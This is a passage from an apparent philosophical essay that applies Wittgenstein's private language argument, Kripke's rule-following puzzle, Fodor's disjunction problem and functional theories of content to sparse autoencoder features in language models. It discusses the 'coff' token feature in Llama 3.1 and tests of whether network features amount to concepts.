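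Many early commentators thought the problem was that the diarist must rely on memory and can never check today's sensation against the first one. On this reading the argument is weak, because people who use public words rely on memory too. Defenders answered that other people can correct our memories of public things, and critics replied that a claim can be true even if nobody could correct it. Anthony Kenny then pointed out that Wittgenstein was writing about remembering what "S" means, not about never misapplying it. The encyclopedia entry adds that even a perfect memory would not help, because the diarist never managed to give "S" a meaning that she could later remember.

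On another reading, known as the community view, the diarist lacks other speakers. The usual objection is that a Robinson Crusoe who had been alone since birth could invent signs for the plants on his island. According to the encyclopedia entry, he could, because he lives in a world that does not depend on his impressions of it and can be wrong about which plant is which. Language might still be essentially social, just as chess is essentially a game for two even though someone can play it alone. For networks, the most useful reading is that the diarist lacks an independent standard, because a network has no companions but has surroundings that do not depend on its internal states.

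Wittgenstein also describes how the diarist could get a standard for using "S" correctly. Suppose she discovers that whenever she writes "S", an instrument shows that her blood pressure has gone up. The sign now has a use, and she can be wrong when she writes it. But its meaning is public, something like "my blood pressure is rising", and it no longer matters whether the feeling is the same each time.

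When a sparse autoencoder first produces a feature, the feature is a numbered direction with no definition, just as "S" had no definition on the first day. If we say the feature means whatever kind of text activates it, we repeat the fourth step, and the feature can never be active on the wrong text.

### A finite record fits many rules

Saul Kripke, an American philosopher, drew a more general puzzle from Wittgenstein in a 1982 book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality* point out that he presented it as an argument that had struck him and did not endorse it. Suppose someone has never dealt with numbers larger than 57. When we ask her for 68 + 57, she says 125. A sceptic replies that she should have said 5, because by "plus" she has always meant "quus", a rule that gives the ordinary sum if both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise.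 Every sum she has done, such as 7 + 14 = 21, fits both addition and quus. She may protest that she learned to add by counting, but the sceptic can ask what she meant by "count".

Kripke rejected the answer that she meant plus because she was disposed to say 125. He argued that a person's dispositions are finite, since nobody can add numbers that take longer than a lifetime to read, whereas addition covers all numbers. People are also disposed to make mistakes. If "plus" meant whatever rule fits a person's dispositions, someone who regularly forgets to carry the one would be correctly following a different rule. More generally, Kripke complained that describing what someone is disposed to do leaves out what she should do, which is what meaning concerns. Guardo writes in *The Argument from Normativity against Dispositional Analyses of Meaning* that neither Kripke nor his followers spelled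 this argument out in full, and that it has a poor reputation as a result.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* quotes Paul Boghossian's remark that the argument behind this puzzle never relies on what kind of thing has the content, so if it works at all, it works for thoughts as well as words. It should then work for features too.

Labels for features face the finite-record problem directly, because the model that proposes a label is given only a sample of texts. Suppose there are only ten possible texts and the model is given four of them. There are 2⁶ = 64 ways of sorting the other six into those that fall under the concept and those that don't, and all 64 agree with the sample. Most of these concepts would be bizarre and can sensibly be ignored, but some of the rivals are ordinary. Ronge and colleagues examined five features in one layer of Llama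 3.1, all with labels about coffee. For each label they chose ten terms that ought to suit it especially well, such as "Latte art" and "Corner café" for "references to cafes and coffee culture". The feature with the matching label responded most strongly on only two of the five lists.

Researchers have an advantage over Kripke's sceptic because they can run the network on any text they like. A model such as Llama accepts a limited number of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so it has finitely many possible inputs, and its weights determine how active each feature is on every one. In principle, researchers could therefore record a feature's activation on every possible input, and any quus-like surprises would appear in that record.

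But we could not tell from a complete record which activations were correct. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normativity of Meaning and Content*, a theory needs both the facts that are supposed to determine content and a principle specifying which facts determine which content. Without the principle, we could assign any contents to the same facts. For a feature, the facts are the weights and the full record of activations.

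Kripke suggested, on Wittgenstein's behalf, that we look to other people. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, we can judge that someone means green by "green" if her use of the word agrees with ours. By this standard, a feature would be about coffee if it is active where people would speak of coffee, and its activations on coffins would be errors because people would not call coffins coffee. But this assumes that we should judge the feature by the word "coffee" rather than some other word. We have a reason to do so with people, since they say "coffee" themselves and accept correction, whereas a feature got the name from a labeller.

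### Coffee, coffins and "coff"

Fodor showed that the simplest principle, that a state means whatever reliably causes it, does not work. Suppose horses usually cause someone to think "horse", but on dark nights cows do too. We want to say that the thought is about horses and that she is wrong about the cows. But under this principle, the thought means "horse, or cow on a dark night", so she is right every time. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem because the content becomes a list of alternatives joined by "or".

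Ronge and colleagues found a real example in the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1, using a ready-made dictionary of about 32,000 features for each of its 32 layers. Feature 30028 in layer 29 had the automatic label "references to coffee". When they gave the model a short passage describing coffee shops and then coffins, the feature was active on the piece "coff" in both "coffeeshop" and "coffins".

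"Coffee" is common enough that Llama treats it as a single token, without a separate "coff" piece. In another passage, about a barista, the feature was not active on "coffee" or any of the words around it. The researchers first write as if the feature covers both coffee and coffins, but later state that it is active on the token "coff" and not on coffee terms. If the later statement is right, the feature also fails the condition they took from Freiesleben, that it should be active when instances of the concept appear.

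What counts as an error depends on which content we choose.

| Proposed content | Inactive on "coffee" | Active on "coffeeshop" | Active on "coffins" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | error | correct | error |
| Coffee or coffins | error | correct | correct |
| The letters c-o-f-f | error | correct | correct |
| The token "coff" | correct | correct | correct |

If the feature refers to the token "coff", every entry is correct, and Ronge and colleagues conclude that it refers to this token and not to coffee or coffins. That seems the best choice, but having the fewest errors is not enough to justify it. A list of everything that activates the feature would never produce an error, so choosing by errors alone would bring back the disjunction problem. The token is a better candidate than such a list because it is one simple thing that explains both why the feature activates where it does and why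 it does not activate on "coffee".

Steering gives some further support. The researchers had the model continue a sentence about five people at a funeral who "lowered the". It normally wrote "coffin", but when they pushed the feature down, at a coefficient of −20, it wrote "casket", which names the same object but doesn't begin with "coff". When they pushed the feature up on the prompt "My favorite drink is", the model kept naming a margarita at strengths of 1, 2 and 5, and switched to coffee at 10. The drink result fits a tendency to write words that begin with "coff", with the rest of the sentence determining which word, but on its own it would fit a coffee feature equally well.

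In a better test, researchers strengthened a feature labelled as being about Morocco in two different settings. The feature was also active on parts of "morsel" and "moral". Strengthening it changed the ending of a sentence about a North African country from "Algeria" to "Morocco". But "My day starts" continued with "in the morning", with "morning" repeated and no mention of Morocco. A feature for the country should not have that effect.

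These are single examples, run with a fixed seed, and Ronge and colleagues make no claim about how common such features are. They also found labels that fitted well, including one for expressions of regret and sadness. Feature 9463 in layer 18, "mentions of coffee and related terms", was active on words such as "espresso" and on coffee terms in German and Japanese translations of the same passage, which no single string of letters could explain. But it was also active on part of "Covfefe", a famous typo in a tweet by Donald Trump, and it is much more tempting to call this an error.

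Fodor proposed a way to tell the two kinds of case apart. Cows cause "horse" thoughts only because horses do. If horses stopped causing them, cows would stop too, but horses would still cause them if cows stopped, so the thoughts are about horses. In the feature from layer 29, the responses to "coffeeshop" and "coffins" both depend on the response to "coff", and neither depends on the other. This again favours the reading that the feature represents the token. The feature from layer 18 doesn't depend on a single token in this way, because it responds to different tokens in different languages. If it responds to "Covfefe" only because "Covfefe" looks like "coffee", that response is a mistake by Fodor's test. Nobody seems to have checked this, but one could look for a small change to the weights that removes one response and leaves the other.

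It is still unclear why one-way dependence should make something an error. A carpet stain can depend on a roof leak, and the leak on a storm, without the stain being right or wrong about anything. Many philosophers have therefore looked for a standard of correctness in what a state is for.

### What a state is for

A heart that stops pumping has failed, because its function is to pump blood. It has that function because our ancestors' hearts pumped blood, which is why hearts were passed on. In the 1980s, Ruth Millikan extended this account to what internal states represent. On her theory, a state represents whatever had to be true on the past occasions when the parts of the system that use it did so successfully. A frog snaps its tongue at small dark moving things. In the past this fed frogs only when the thing was food, so the state that triggers the tongue means food, and a frog that snaps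 at a plastic pellet has made a mistake.

Fred Dretske gave learning the same role. On his view, a state acquires the function of indicating something when learning gives it control over behaviour because it indicates that thing. In Nicholas Shea's more recent version, natural selection, learning from feedback and a system's own survival can all create functions. He identifies a state's content with the information that explains how the system performed those functions. Both versions suit neural networks better than a theory restricted to evolution.

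A language model like Llama gets most of its training from predicting text. At each position, it assigns a probability $p$ to the token that actually comes next, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the penalty $-\ln p$. Suppose that "coffins" splits into "coff" and "ins". After "coff", the penalty is about 4.6 if the model gives "ins" a probability of 0.01, and about 0.7 if it gives 0.5. A state that is active on "coff" can lower the penalty by making the few continuations that complete an English word more likely, whether the text is about cafés or funerals. If training kept the state for this reason, the later layers succeed when the current token is "coff", so the state is serving its function when it activates on "coffins", and the error was in the label.

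The functional answer gives a different result for the multilingual feature in layer 18. Its activity could help later layers predict "mug" or "barista" before the word appears, which improves prediction only when the text is about coffee. If it makes such words more likely after "Covfefe" in a text about politics, the prediction gets worse, which is an error by the standard that shaped the model. It is still an error even if tolerating misspellings improved prediction overall, as it may have, since web pages contain many misspellings of "coffee". Similarly, a frog benefits overall from snapping at anything small and dark, but it makes an error when it snaps at a pellet that isn't food.

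Whether a third feature in the study is applied correctly depends on the standard used. Feature 7546 in layer 18, labelled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee", was not active on the word "coffee" alone but was active after phrases such as "cup of" and "drank", including in "cup of poison". Ronge and colleagues consider it too sensitive to context for its label. But if the later layers use it to predict what people say about things that someone drinks, then its activation on "cup of poison" is correct, and activation on "coffee" alone, which could refer to a bean or a colour, might not be.

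All this assumes that the later layers do use these features. Training shaped the network, but a second network found the directions, and a direction that nothing downstream relies on has no function. Researchers can test for reliance by ablation, which means setting a feature to zero on texts where it is naturally active and measuring how the predictions change. Ronge and colleagues cite a footnote by Templeton and colleagues, who found that the strength of a feature's activation predicted the effect of ablation much less well than an estimate based on the feature's influence on the output. So a feature can be highly active on some text without affecting the predictions much. Subtracting the "coff" direction changed a word in the funeral sentence, but this does not show how much the model normally depends on that direction.

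Even where a feature clearly has a function, the theory may not determine a single content. Other philosophers who accept functional theories say that the frog's state means "small dark moving thing", since that is what its eyes detect, and that the frog makes no error when it responds to a pellet. Similarly, the "coff" state could mean that the current token is "coff", or, as the steering results suggest, that a word beginning with "coff" is due. Millikan allows some simple states to describe and direct at once, so the "coff" state may do both.

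Fodor had a deeper objection. If every small dark thing in the frog's pond is a fly, then selection for catching flies and selection for catching small dark things are the same history, which gives no basis for choosing one description over the other. Likewise, if "coff" appeared in the training text only in words for coffee or coffins, training would have rewarded a detector of the token and a detector of words for coffee or coffins equally. In practice the text surely also includes "coffers", and if the tokenizer splits off "coff" there too, training did distinguish the two. Real training data are varied enough to rule out many strange alternatives in this way, but they could not rule out a property that coincided perfectly with the token in all of the data.

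Even with more varied text, training penalizes a model for predicting the next word badly, whether or not the text is true of coffee. If every page in the training data claimed that coffee cures gout, a model would score well by predicting it, and nothing in its training would count against the claim. The functional theory can therefore connect a feature to text about coffee fairly easily, but it can connect the feature to the drink only through the people who wrote the text.

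### A network without a history

If history determines content, then two things that are now exactly alike can differ in what they represent. In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined lightning destroying him in a swamp and, by coincidence, turning a dead tree into his exact physical replica, Swampman. Swampman walks home, greets Davidson's friends and seems to write philosophy. Davidson held that Swampman could not recognise anyone, or mean anything by words he had never learned, a conclusion many people find hard to accept.

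A neural network provides an even clearer case. A random number generator could in principle produce a file identical to the weights of Llama 3.1, but with 8 billion weights of 16 bits each, the chance is one in 2 to the power of 128 billion, so this will not happen. The accidental model would give the same output as the real one for every input, and a sparse autoencoder would find the same features in it. Yet on a strictly historical theory, "coff" activations have content in the real Llama but not in the accidental one.

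Millikan accepts this kind of result. She would say that Swampman's heart also lacks the function of pumping blood, even though it does pump blood. But on Shea's theory, Swampman would soon begin to learn from feedback and so acquire functions. A network with fixed weights does not learn from use, but people might keep the accidental file because its answers were helpful, and this could give it functions of a kind.

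Appealing only to what the state does now, and not to its history, would avoid the problem by giving the two files the same contents, but it would also remove the distinction between success and failure. The state now responds to both "coffee" and "Covfefe", and only its history makes one response a success and the other a failure. Keeping history in the account seems reasonable despite the problem, because the models that people actually study have a history, and a copied file exists because of how the original turned out. But researchers then cannot always tell from the weights alone which activations are errors. They also need to know what the model was rewarded for, and Meta has not published Llama's training data.

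### Wittgenstein and machines

Fodor had already used computers to argue against Wittgenstein in *The Language of Thought* (1975). He argued that people think in an inner code that they never had to learn, and he knew that critics would call it a private language. *Does Artificial Intelligence Use Private Language?* (Miller, 2021) presents his defence as a dilemma. If "private" means that only the owner could know what the code is about, then the inner code is not private, because psychologists can investigate it from outside. If "private" means only that no community shares it, then private languages are possible, because a computer's machine code is one. The computer uses its code consistently because of how engineers built it, and no other speaker has to correct it.

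Miller thinks that deep learning weakens this defence. A conventional program's states have meaning only because people read meaning into them, so we can't learn about a real inner life from them. Deep networks, he thinks, do have contentful states of their own. But understanding those states requires a context shared with the network, because following the changes in the underlying numbers isn't enough, and a shared context makes error possible. Miller concludes that the language of artificial intelligence is not private and that Wittgenstein was right.

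The coffee feature supports part of this. Ronge and colleagues learned nothing from its direction in layer 29 until they fed the model passages in English, which exposed the bad label. But researchers could need a shared context to find out what a state means even if the state already had that meaning, just as a doctor needs instruments to measure a blood pressure the patient already has. Miller would also have to explain why only deep networks have contentful states of their own. On the functional theory, a state has content because learning shaped it for some use, and learning shapes states in small, shallow networks too.

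Others have read Wittgenstein as supporting the neural network approach to language. In *Wittgenstein and Connectionism* (1993), Stephen Mills found many similarities between Wittgenstein's later views on mastering a language and those of researchers who modelled it with networks instead of explicit rules. In 2020, Lowney, Levy, Meroney and Gayler went further and applied such a model to the private language argument. In their model, each occurrence of a word produces a long list of numbers that means nothing by itself. A memory pools many of these lists, and what they have in common becomes a symbol that the system can combine with other symbols.

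They connected it with another of Wittgenstein's examples. Everyone has a box whose contents they call a "beetle", and nobody can look into anyone else's box. The boxes might contain different things, or nothing, and people could still use the word in the same way. So whatever is in the box plays no part in the word's meaning. Giovanni Galli argues in *Language Models and the Private Language Argument* (2024) that the model fails to capture this example. One reason to agree with him, regardless of how well the model explains learning, is that the example depends on nobody else being able to see the beetle, whereas anyone with the program can print every list of numbers in the memory.

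Galli also holds that Wittgenstein's argument applies to deep learning, even if we distinguish a strong and a weak sense of "private language". He argues, as he did in *Languages Network Models* (2022), that people learn and use words in contexts with public features, and that language models rely on such contexts too. This is plainly true of the input to a model trained on web pages, so the model's features can be right or wrong about something outside them. But they need not be right or wrong about the same things as our words, as "coff" shows.

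A network's activations are not private in Wittgenstein's sense, because people can inspect them, whereas his diarist's words refer to something only she can know. But inspection alone does not give activations meaning. We could print every number in a network with random weights, just as we could with Llama, but none of its activations would be correct or incorrect. The diarist's problem was that nothing independent of her impressions determined whether she used "S" correctly, and letting other people observe what she called "S" would not have solved it. In a trained network, the training text and the later layers can provide an independent standard.

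A feature that nobody can name could also be applied correctly or wrongly. Suppose a direction tracks a regularity in word order that no reader has noticed, and later layers use it to make better predictions. The direction could be active in the wrong places, and a researcher could discover this by comparing its activity with the text. Wittgenstein's argument gives no reason to deny that the feature has content, though it doesn't show that anyone already has the concept.

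## When an activation pattern does the work of a concept

A frog's fly-detecting state can be right or wrong, but perhaps all the frog can do with it is snap. A person who has the concept of a fly can recognise one in a photograph or a poem, imagine a fly the size of a dog, and conclude that the fly on the window has six legs. A feature needs some of this versatility before it makes sense to ask whether people have the same concept. Philosophers disagree about how much it needs, but most of what they ask for falls under four conditions:

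- Recurrence: the same pattern appears whenever the system deals with the thing in question, whatever the surroundings.
- Combination: the pattern can join with others, as in the thought of a giant fly, and keeps its meaning when it does.
- Use: the system relies on the pattern in computing its output.
- Inference: the pattern leads the system to conclusions that follow from its meaning.

### Fodor's requirements as tests

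*Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (Lovering and Pavlick, 2022) turns Fodor's 1998 requirements for concepts into tests that a network can pass or fail. According to Fodor, concepts act as causes and effects in the mind, apply to things in the world, and are parts of thoughts and of other concepts. People learn many of them, and different people can share them. Lovering and Pavlick left out learning, since hardly anyone doubts that networks learn. They combined the requirements that concepts apply to the world and can be shared into one test, which a network passes if it labels things as an ideal human observer would.

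The task was to label simple drawings of 18 kinds, which had invented names such as "dax" and "blick". Each kind combined one of three layouts (horizontal, vertical or ring), one of three shapes (rectangle, oval or polygon) and one of two outlines (clean or fuzzy). A dax, for example, had clean ovals in a horizontal layout. The researchers ran the drawings through five image networks, three of them pretrained on large image collections. They then fitted linear probes to each network's final activations, one to classify the kind and others to detect the separate properties.

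The networks named about 98 per cent of the drawings correctly. In a harder version, each kind had its own usual colour in the training set, so nearly every dax was red. When colour no longer helped, the three experienced networks still named about 75 per cent of the drawings correctly, compared with under 6 per cent for guessing. People who had seen three examples of each kind did worse than the networks on the original task, mainly because fuzzy edges are hard to see in small drawings. Their majority answer was right 63 per cent of the time.

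### Recurrence

To test whether "vertical" is the same pattern in different drawings, Lovering and Pavlick trained the layout probe only on drawings with the same shape and outline, such as clean ovals, then tested it on other kinds, such as fuzzy rectangles. These probes were right about 75 per cent of the time, compared with 33 or 50 per cent for guessing, and they did better when trained on a wider variety of drawings. So the networks represented "vertical" in much the same way across different kinds of drawings.

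For a language model, the context is the surrounding text. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, gave the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 a reverse dictionary task. Each prompt listed one or more descriptions with their matching words and ended with a new description, such as "Earth's natural satellite", and the model had to supply the word. It gave exactly the right word 79.5 per cent of the time after one example and 89.5 per cent after 24. In a variation, one of the examples paired the final description with a wrong answer, such as a random string of letters. Llama copied the wrong answer when it had no other example, but increasingly gave the right word as the researchers added correct examples of other concepts.

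Xu and colleagues also compared the activations that the model computed from the descriptions. They correlated distances as Laakso and Cottrell did, but between contexts instead of networks. The distances after one example correlated at 0.800 with those after 120 examples, and the distances after 24 examples correlated at 0.970. They call the resulting structure context-independent. This describes the relations among the concepts well, but it may not be true of the individual activations. If the whole space rotated between two contexts, the distances would stay the same, but a later layer that detected "moon" by a fixed direction would miss it. We need evidence about a single feature to show that it recurs across contexts.

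Studies that test models in several languages provide such evidence. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They used a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, whose 30 million features stand in for part of the network's computation. This let them trace how features influenced one another as the model produced its answer.

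The researchers grouped 27 features as multilingual, and 20 of these were active on all three prompts. But after they discarded everything that contributed little to the answer, only 10 of the 27 remained for all three. A feature can therefore be active in three languages but matter to the answer in only one or two of them. English also had a special status in this model, because the multilingual features for "large" often had stronger direct connections to the English word than to its French or Chinese equivalents.

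Lindsey and colleagues then compared the features active on whole paragraphs with those active on their translations. The middle layers shared the most features across languages, while the first and last layers had mostly language-specific ones. Larger models share more, according to Anthropic's summary. One feature in the "opposite of small" study made the model more likely to write the Chinese word for "big". This feature doesn't meet the recurrence condition for the concept of largeness, because it plays no part in giving the same answer in English or French, so it is better described as standing for a word.

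Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, studied how two models represent grammar in 23 languages. The models were the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, whose training text was over 90 per cent English, and Aya 23, which its developers designed for those languages. For each language and each concept, such as gender or past tense, the researchers fitted a probe and found the 32 features that influenced it most. They measured the overlap between languages by dividing the number of shared features by the total number of distinct features. The overlap reached 50 per cent, which for two languages means they shared about 21 of their 32 features. Feature 22860 was among the most influential for gender in all 15 languages that mark it.

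The probes depended heavily on shared features. When Brinkmann and colleagues removed every feature that ranked highly in at least two languages, the accuracy of Llama's probes fell to 61 per cent. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features lowered it to 64 per cent, so that quarter accounted for most of the drop. The sharing does not seem to depend on English dominating the training text. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports that models retrained on different mixtures of languages formed shared representations even when no language was dominant.

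### Combination

If "oval" is a component of "dax", it should be possible to take it away and leave "horizontal" and "clean" intact. Lovering and Pavlick tested this by deleting the direction that best separated, say, the shapes from one another. To delete a direction $d$ of length 1 from an activation $x$, we compute

$$x - (x \cdot d)\,d$$

where $x \cdot d$ measures how far $x$ extends along $d$. Suppose the direction for "oval" is (1, 0), the direction for "horizontal" is (0.8, 0.6), and the activation is (4, 3), which extends 5 along "horizontal". Deleting "oval" leaves (0, 3), which extends only 1.8 along "horizontal". The two directions overlap, so removing one damages the other. If "horizontal" were at (0, 1) instead, it would measure 3 both before and after.

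The networks mostly passed. After the deletion, probes could hardly detect the deleted property, but they usually still detected the other two more than 75 per cent of the time. Lovering and Pavlick admit that this pass mark is arbitrary. When they fitted the probes on a narrow range of drawings, deleting one property sometimes made the others harder to detect.

Brinkmann and colleagues provide a likely example of features that fail to serve as concepts. On average, two grammatical values, such as "past tense" and "plural", shared 13.9 per cent of their multilingual features, but "masculine" and "singular" shared 40.6 per cent. The French pronoun "il" is both masculine and singular, and a model could reasonably have one feature for such words. But that feature would stand for the pair and could not serve as the concept of either, because it could not contribute "masculine" alone to a representation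 of something masculine and plural.

All of Lovering and Pavlick's compounds were also simple lists of properties, so their order didn't matter. "Jerry loves Paul" and "Paul loves Jerry" have the same parts but different meanings, so a system that represents only which parts are present would confuse them. *The Philosophy of Language Models*, a survey of the field by Millière and Buckner (2026), describes one way language models deal with this. Feng and Steinhardt found that, on some tasks, models add a kind of tag to each activation. If Ann has a cat and Bob has a dog, "Ann" and "cat" receive one tag and "Bob" and "dog" another, which keeps the pairs apart.

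Evidence on combination in general is mixed. According to Millière and Buckner, standard networks score almost perfectly when a test puts familiar words into familiar sentence structures. In tests published in 2022, they nearly always failed when the structure was new, for example when a phrase like "on the table" described the subject of a sentence but had described only objects in the training examples. Later researchers traced part of the problem to accidental regularities in the test data, and the networks improved significantly once these were removed.

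### Use

A probe can find information that the network never relies on. Lovering and Pavlick checked for this when they tested Fodor's requirement that concepts act as causes. They deleted information about layout from each network's representations, then used a probe to name the drawing. The probe should have had to guess among three kinds of drawing that differ only in layout, and so should have got the layout right a third of the time. It did far better than that on all five networks, so all five failed the test.

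The naming probe can keep working after the layout probe stops detecting layout if the two probes read different parts of the activation. For example, if the first two numbers in an activation both track layout, and the layout probe reads only the first while the naming probe reads only the second, then deleting the first number disables the layout probe but doesn't affect the naming probe. Lovering and Pavlick suggest that something like this happened, perhaps because the networks had separate patterns for whole combinations, such as "horizontal oval", as well as for their parts.

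They also point out that their deletion method may be at fault. It removed only information that a linear probe could read, and in the main experiment it removed only the most prominent direction for each property. When they removed more directions, the networks got worse at every property, including those that should have been unaffected. Since they tested each network together with the deletion method, they could not tell which had failed.

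Researchers have since had more success with language models. Millière and Buckner cite work by Lasri and colleagues, who erased information about singular and plural from a model's activations and found that it became worse at making verbs agree with their subjects. Millière and Buckner also propose a test for cases where a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject. Researchers can check whether a probe reads the activation as plural, then shift the activation towards singular and see whether the verb changes. If both happen, there is good reason to think that the model mistook the subject's number and that this caused the wrong verb.

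Brinkmann and colleagues changed single features while Llama was translating sentences between English, French, German and Turkish. Changing one feature was often enough to alter the tense, gender or number of the translation, usually without affecting the other grammatical properties. But for some concepts one feature was not enough, and the researchers often had to push features well beyond their natural range. Some features that strongly affected a probe did not have a similar effect on what the model wrote. Such a feature carries information about a grammatical concept but fails the condition of use, at least for writing.

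These studies show that networks can meet the condition that all five of Lovering and Pavlick's networks failed. But the studies used different networks and tasks, so they do not show that the original five would pass with a better deletion method.

### Inference

A feature can affect the output without supporting any sensible conclusion. Anthropic once let the public talk to a version of Claude 3 Sonnet with its Golden Gate Bridge feature kept strongly active. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) quotes its reply to a question about the highest-calorie food at McDonald's: "The Golden Gate Bridge itself." The feature influenced the answer, but nothing about the bridge implies that answer. A test of inference has to show that changing a feature changes the conclusions that depend on it and leaves others unchanged.

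Lindsey and colleagues ran such a test with the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with "Austin". Their tracing suggested that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce the answer. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features from a similar sentence about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". When they suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals. The Texas features worked like a premise that the model could combine with another to reach a conclusion.

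The researchers found a more surprising case in arithmetic. One feature was active when the model added a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, as in 36 + 59. It was also active in a list of references, where the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. The text doesn't mention addition. When they replaced this feature with the one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998, which ends in 8 as 9 + 9 does.

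These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only a small part of the computation. For the Dallas prompt, they found that a memorised shortcut operated alongside the two-step route.

A network that relies only on memory fails this condition. In an experiment that Beckmann and Queloz describe, Nanda and colleagues trained a small network on addition that starts again from 0 at 113, as a clock starts again at 12. So 55 + 71 is 13, because 126 − 113 = 13. The network soon got every training example right but did badly on sums it had not seen. At that stage it could use its representation of 55 to retrieve stored answers but not to work out new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100 per cent.

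The researchers found that the network had learned to treat each number as an angle on a circle. To add $a$ and $b$, it combined their angles and then gave each possible answer $c$ a score that depended on

$$\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

This score is 1 when $c$ is the right answer. With $k = 1$, the answers on either side score about 0.998, which is too close to 1 to tell them apart reliably. With $k = 14$ they score only 0.71, but an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998. The network therefore added up the scores for five values of $k$, since only the right answer scores highly on all of them. Its representation of 55 then supported the correct conclusion when combined with any other number.

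Lovering and Pavlick's results on inference are harder to interpret. A network that infers names from parts should call a drawing a dax if it detects clean ovals in a horizontal layout, and should give the name for rectangles if it misclassifies the ovals as rectangles. They examined each layer to see whether errors about the parts led to matching errors about the whole. The overall error rates were about as expected. If each of the three property probes were right 90 per cent of the time and erred independently, all three would be right on about 73 per cent of drawings. But in most networks, the probes for the parts and the probe for the whole erred on different drawings in every layer except the last. This might mean that the networks did not infer the name from the parts. Lovering and Pavlick consider the result inconclusive, because both kinds of probe may have been guessing at layers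 where the network had not yet identified the shape.

The condition also leaves open which inferences about Texas a feature has to support, the same question that molecularists face about words.

### Whether this is enough for a concept

Beckmann and Queloz believe features like the one for the Golden Gate Bridge already amount to a basic kind of conceptual understanding. In their view, a model that connects many descriptions and pictures of the bridge to a single feature does what a person does when bringing different appearances of a thing under one concept. They require the feature to respond to the thing, to be specific to it, and to affect the model's output. They add that understanding a concept largely means grasping its connections with other concepts, such as the connection between "bachelor" and "unmarried". They say certain layers provide these connections, so that an active "cat"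 feature also activates "mammal" and "furriness".

Beckmann and Queloz do not claim that models understand things as people do. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, for example, one part of the network estimates that the sum is near 92 while another computes that it ends in 5, and together these give 95. When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had done this, its answer described carrying the 1, the method taught in school. Beckmann and Queloz also grant that sparse autoencoders may find features that do not really belong to the model, which would weaken the case for any particular feature. Still, the combination of recurrence, use and inference makes it hard to dismiss the best examples as mere correlations.

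Fisher argues in *Distinctively Human* that language models lack concepts, drawing on Shea's account in *Concepts at the Interface*. On this account, a concept such as lavender can be part of an abstract thought, as when someone reasons that lavender is a purple plant and therefore some plants are purple. It is also a "plug and play" device that connects to a person's senses, movements and feelings. Someone deciding whether to plant lavender by the front door can imagine how it would look there and how the bees would sound. Fisher argues that a language model can't simulate seeing, smelling or picking lavender because it can't do any of these things, so it fails the plug-and-play test for having concepts.

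She also says that language models don't seem to have anything like a long-term memory for facts, and merely produce text that happens to express them. This is hard to reconcile with the Dallas experiment, in which the answer depended on stored information about which state Dallas is in and that state's capital. Her point about the senses is stronger, because although Claude 3 Sonnet's bridge feature responded to pictures, recognising a picture is not the same as imagining a scene to make a decision.

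Shea, in *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*, agrees that current language models do not think in this hybrid way, but does not conclude that they lack concepts. He regards "concept" as a theoretical term that can be defined narrowly or widely. A narrow definition could require everything he finds in human thinking, including working memory and control of attention. A wide one could require only that a representation combine freely with others, in which case young children, some animals and some computer systems might have concepts too. He thinks the important thing is to specify which abilities we mean and what they explain. He adds that a model may learn from text how similar colours are to one another, and that it is unclear whether running through those similarities would count as a kind of sensory simulation.

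Shea's reply is convincing about the word "concept", but it doesn't remove Fisher's contrast between people and language models. It also fits Lalumera's functional identity, which lets two people share the concept of lavender even if they would imagine it very differently. If free combination is the minimum requirement for a concept, though, the case for language models depends on the condition with the most mixed evidence.

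### A unit that only one network has

A feature that meets all four conditions might still exist in only one network, because each condition concerns what happens inside a single system. For example, suppose drawings are either round or square and either clean or fuzzy. One network has a unit for "round" and a unit for "clean". Another also has a unit for "round", but its second unit is active on clean round drawings and fuzzy square ones, which we can call "matched".

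| Drawing | Round | Clean | Matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean round | yes | yes | yes |
| Fuzzy round | yes | no | no |
| Clean square | no | yes | no |
| Fuzzy square | no | no | yes |

The second network can tell all four kinds apart because each has a different combination of "round" and "matched". Its "matched" unit recurs in round and square drawings of any size, and combines both with "round" and with its absence. Without this unit, the network would confuse clean round shapes with fuzzy round ones. The unit also supports inferences, since anything round and matched must be clean. The first network has no such unit, yet both networks name every drawing correctly. Lovering and Pavlick's test for Fodor's publicity requirement checks only the names, so both networks would pass it.

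The meaning of "matched" is public, because the table defines it and anyone can learn it. But two systems that agree on every drawing can still group the drawings differently internally. The multilingual studies don't rule this out. Feature 22860 helped detect gender in 15 languages, but all 15 went through the same weights and dictionary, and a second dictionary trained from a different random starting point might not contain the feature.

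## Whether the same features return when the analysis is repeated

Suppose one dictionary contains a feature for grammatical gender, and a second dictionary, trained on the same activations of the same network, does not. The network has not changed, so the difference must come from the analysis. Until researchers know why only one run found the feature, they have little reason to think the network has it, let alone that other networks or people have the same concept. A feature should therefore at least reappear when the analysis is repeated before researchers call it shared. Its absence from a repeat run does not prove that the network lacks it, because most runs might miss a real feature.

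### Matching the features of two dictionaries

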